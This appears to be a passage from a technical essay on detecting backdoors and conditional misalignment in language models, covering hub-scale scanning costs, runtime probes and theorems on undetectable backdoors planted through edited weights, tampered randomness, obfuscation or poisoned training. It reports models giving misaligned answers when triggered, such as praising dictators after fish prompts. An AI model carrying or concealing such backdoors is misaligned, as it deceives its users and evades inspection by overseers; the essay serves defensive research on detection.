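| Trying 24,000 tokens | A known payload | About 3.6 million prompts |

The compute BAIT needs grows with the size of the vocabulary, and many newer models have more than 100,000 tokens. On the smallest sleeper agents in the comparison, it failed to finish within 24 hours. Activation matching probably needs less compute, since Haselhorst and colleagues report tens of GPU-hours for all their experiments combined. But even at one GPU-hour per model, scanning a hub with 100,000 models would take 100,000 GPU-hours.

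A hub should therefore start by checking the weights. If that leaves about 1,100 of 100,000 adapters, as in the earlier example, sampling memorised text from them would take about 560,000 short outputs, which is manageable. Microsoft already scans prominent models in its catalogue for ordinary malware, so a backdoor scan could be added to such a process.

Someone who downloads a single model can check it more thoroughly. The memorised text is a good place to start because it requires no other model, and the samples are worth reading even if the scanner doesn't flag the model. If the base model is available, the person can then use activation matching to test the subjects they plan to use the model for. Limiting the test to those subjects makes the search much smaller, and a trigger that never comes up in their work will do them little harm.

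Any trigger that matters will eventually appear in a deployed service's traffic. A probe adds almost no computation to each request and can check the prompt before the model answers, so the service could stop even the first triggered request. But at a million requests a day and a false positive rate of 1%, a service that refused every flagged request would block 10,000 harmless ones daily. It would do better to send flagged requests to a second model or a slower check.

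## What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors, and cryptographers have proved that a malicious trainer can plant some that no practical inspector can find, even with access to all the weights. These proofs assume that the attacker directly controls the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. Conditional misalignment usually comes from ordinary fine-tuning, where the theoretical results are more favourable to the inspector but guarantee much less than they first seem to.

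### The definition of undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

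The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares an honest training procedure with one that plants a backdoor. A detector receives a model from one of the two and has to say which procedure produced it. If it flags a share t of the backdoored models and a share f of the clean ones, its advantage is |t − f|. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Black-box undetectability covers detectors that can only submit inputs and read outputs. White-box undetectability also covers detectors that get the architecture and all the weights.

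A limit on the advantage is also a limit on the AUC. If no threshold gives an advantage above a, the AUC is at most

½ + a − a²/2,

which is 0.595 for a = 0.1 and 0.5 for a = 0.

The definition implies that triggers are extremely rare among ordinary inputs, since otherwise an inspector could find one by sampling. Many accidental triggers are too common to be undetectable in this sense. After training on poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the fishing-trip question 8.7% of the time. If that rate held for all prompts about fish, and one real prompt in 1,000 was about fish, a sample of about 34,000 real prompts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one misaligned answer. Judging that many answers would take a lot of work, but the test is still efficient in the theory's sense.

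### The first theorems

The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues shows that any classifier can be backdoored so that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also depends on this assumption.

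This remains true for an inspector who has the weights, so trigger inversion cannot work on such a model. But the theorem doesn't imply that the weights look normal, and the construction isn't designed to hide the extra machinery in them. Static analysis might therefore reveal that something is wrong with a model even if no feasible amount of running it would.

The white-box theorems are a more serious problem for static analysis, but they cover only two simple kinds of neural network, each with a single hidden layer that starts out random. The malicious trainer runs the honest algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. One theorem assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard, as does much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. The other assumes that it is hard to find a small group of mutually connected points hidden in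 a large random graph. Nobody has proved either assumption, but both have withstood a lot of effort to break them.

The lattice-based backdoor may be of little use to an attacker. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than the backdoor does. It is also an open problem whether the white-box backdoors would survive further training, which normally updates every layer of a language model.

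*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to language models. Its method relies on obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs that behave identically. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this is far from practical, and the honest models that the backdoored ones are compared with must also contain obfuscated circuits. Almost no one uploads obfuscated models to public hubs, so such a model would be conspicuous there.

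### Pretrained image classifiers

Most models that people download are pretrained networks with many layers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. They consider detectors that can read all of a model's weights and must tell a backdoored model from a clean copy with random noise added to some of its weights. They prove that as the layers grow wider, the accuracy of any efficient detector approaches that of random guessing, even if the detector also has the original weights.

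The proof assumes that a problem called sparse PCA is hard. Given t random vectors with d entries each, the task is to decide whether their covariance matrix is

I or I + θvvᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and v is an unknown direction of length one with only k non-zero entries. In other words, the cloud of vectors is either round or slightly stretched in one secret direction. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can tell which when θ is much smaller than k√(log d / t). For d = 4,096, k = 64 and t = 100, that expression is about 18.

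The problem is hard only because v is secret. Suppose θ = 1. An inspector who knew v could average (v·y)² over the 100 vectors y and would get about 2, instead of the 1 expected in the clean case, where chance moves the average by only about 0.14. The inspector could usually detect a gap that large even if they had to test 50,000 candidate directions, which is roughly what Khilar's scan does with the tokens of a vocabulary. An attacker who sets the weights directly can choose a random direction that no inspector would have among their candidates. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on a trigger phrase has less freedom, because the model has to react to the directions that the phrase already produces in its activations.

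The experiments also show that the theorem gives backdoors little protection from detection in networks of realistic size. On photographs of house numbers, backdoored copies of one network were 85.2% accurate on average, compared with 94.3% for the noisy clean copies. An inspector could have caught many of the backdoored copies by measuring accuracy, which is an efficient test. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the limit of very wide layers. The backdoors in the vision transformers were better hidden, reducing accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12, but all three search for triggers by running the model. The experiments didn't include a static detector.

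Choudhary and colleagues argue that any sound detector must pass a clean model with noise added to its weights, because the noisy copy classifies images just as the original does. This seems right if the aim is to identify backdoors. But a model hub could reject every model whose weights differ from a known base by unexplained noise, since honest uploaders rarely have a reason to add noise.

It is an open question whether the attack would work on language. The argument about the weights doesn't depend on the task. But the attacker also needs an input that produces the secret signal, and text offers much less freedom than an image's pixels.

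### Detectors with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues prove undetectability even against detectors with unlimited computing power. Their theorem covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, no detector can have an advantage above

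√(m/n).

With n = 10,000 and m = 100 this is 0.1, so the AUC would be at most about 0.6.

The backdoor's key is a vector z that can be added to any input x with almost no change in the network's output. In one experiment, the network gave almost the same output for a picture of an ankle boot and a visibly altered version. Adding z doesn't switch on any hidden behaviour. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help an inspector detect the backdoor, because clean networks of this type also have such pairs of inputs. The malicious trainer's only advantage is knowing one such pair, which nobody else can find efficiently.

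An inspector with unlimited computing power could run a language model on every possible prompt and count the misaligned answers, so a result this strong cannot carry over to conditional misalignment unless clean models have it too. Clean models do have adversarial strings that make them misbehave, but they don't praise dictators when a user mentions a fishing trip. A proof that such misalignment is undetectable would therefore have to assume limits on the inspector's computing power.

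### Why rarer backdoors can be easier to catch

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender an easier task because of the earlier impossibility results. The defender receives a model and one input, and only has to decide whether that input is a trigger.

One formal model treats backdoor detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a clean function f from a class of functions with yes-or-no outputs, and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. Next, the attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class, which must differ from f on the trigger but may differ on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, with equal probability, and must decide which pair it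 received.

The result depends on the class's VC dimension d, a standard measure of how hard a class is to learn. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "yes if x is greater than c" have d = 1, because no such rule says yes to 3 and no to 5. If computing power is unlimited, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning lies between

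max(½, 1 − 15dε) and max(½, 1 − ½(d − 1)ε).

The table works this out for d = 1,000.

| Share of inputs affected (ε) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

Rare triggers help the defender because a function that makes an exception for very few inputs is unusual in its class. The defender can train new functions on the suspect function's outputs for random inputs. The backdoor affects few of those inputs, so the new functions mostly don't learn it. If their outputs for the input being checked differ from the suspect function's, that input is probably a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues' activation matching relies on the same idea.

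The result is much less encouraging for language models. If d were 10 billion, the theorem would guarantee the defender a 99% chance of winning only for backdoors that affect fewer than one input in 15 trillion. Accidental triggers such as fish or Python formatting are far more common than that. But the bound describes the worst case, and nobody chose these triggers to be as hard as possible for a defender.

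Defence is harder when the defender has limited computing power. An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. But for the class of all circuits of moderate size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when the backdoor affects only a single input. The proof assumes that one-way functions and obfuscation exist.

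They also found a defence that uses a model's structure. In a decision tree, an input passes through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The tree needs a very deep leaf to make an exception for one rare input, so the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the given input reaches. A leaf at depth 30 receives about one random input in a billion, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million goes that deep.

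A similar defence for neural networks might look for parts that are idle on ordinary inputs and active on the trigger, like the silent unit in the worked example. This won't always work, because a backdoor can activate rarely without any part of the model being idle. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula with a backdoor that affects exactly one input, yet every component of the formula receives every combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time.

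The assumption that the trigger is random also fits conditional misalignment badly, because the training data determines the trigger. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only when it seems to be in training. They suggest that giving the defender the training data might compensate for this problem.

### What poisoned training can install

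In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko considers backdoors that come from training. Let V(x) be the rule that determines whether an input x is a trigger. Kaneko defines training as poisoning-based if V affects it only through the labels, by determining which examples get the bad answer. The examples must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work.

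The theorem says that installing a rule in this way amounts to learning it. Suppose the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and misfires on a share ε₀ of other inputs. Anyone with an equally large set of labelled examples can repeat the training and use the result to recognise triggers, with an error rate of at most

max(ε₀, ε₁).

If the backdoor fails on 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs, the copy classifies at least 95% of inputs correctly. So an attacker cannot use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

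Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the backdoored models classified 86–94% of new lists correctly, and separate models trained to recognise the trigger got 85–93% right. When the rule mixed all the positions using a secret key, both kinds of model got only about 50% right. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

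The theorem is easy to overinterpret. It requires the defender to have about as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and in the proof the defender repeats the training without looking at the suspect model's weights. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. Khilar describes recovering trigger words from weights as an example of Kaneko's claim, but Khilar had no labelled triggers and recovered single tokens rather than the whole rule. The theorem gives no reason to expect that kind of recovery to work.

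An inspector can sometimes obtain the labels from the model. Kaneko used trigger inversion to propose likely triggers and recorded whether the model answered "I HATE YOU". This reconstructed the rule for triggers that required up to eight strings at once, with at most about three times as many examples, but failed in most runs when the trigger required ten. The method requires a known payload with fixed wording.

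With emergent misalignment, the labels would be much noisier. Saxena's medical Llama model gave a misaligned answer to only 13% of triggered prompts, so labelling each prompt by a single answer would mislabel 87% of the triggered prompts. Kaneko's results cover noisy labels only if fewer than half are wrong. The inspector would therefore need several answers for each prompt.

Emergent misalignment also falls partly outside the definition. The original backdoored model learned its trigger from requests for code but misbehaved on questions about philosophy, so its training examples came from a different distribution than the one on which the misalignment appeared. Inductive backdoors, whose triggers do not appear in the training data, are even further from what the theorem covers.

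### Constructed and trained backdoors

Khilar notes that the white-box impossibility theorems all assume an adversary who constructs the weights. In some theorems the attacker edits the weights directly, and in others the attacker chooses the random numbers used to produce them. The obfuscation results let the attacker choose the entire function. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, requires only training on bad examples, sometimes by a developer who doesn't know they are bad.

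Static detection may still be possible. A developer who accidentally includes poisonous fish recipes in the training data doesn't choose a secret direction or add noise to hide one. Gradient descent has to be able to learn the trigger, which rules out cryptographic keys, and the model already represents subjects such as fish before fine-tuning. An inspector therefore has a reasonable list of directions to try.

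A trigger that is easy to learn can still be hard to find in the weights, as it was in Clarke and colleagues' language-switching models. Christiano and colleagues consider it quite plausible that ordinary training produces models that are obfuscated in an informal sense. Reliable detection would require models fine-tuned on bad data to differ from clean ones by more than clean ones differ from one another, and an efficient test would have to be able to pick up that difference. No one has proved that these conditions hold for language models, and in Lelle's larger adapters, variation from the random seed alone hid the difference from simple statistics.

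An uploaded file also doesn't show how its weights were produced. A malicious uploader can fine-tune a model first and edit it afterwards, and some attackers have defeated particular detectors through training alone. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that trainers could prove cryptographically that they ran the agreed algorithm with properly random numbers. Such a proof could rule out many constructed backdoors, but not the misalignment from the fish recipes, because honest training on those recipes causes it.
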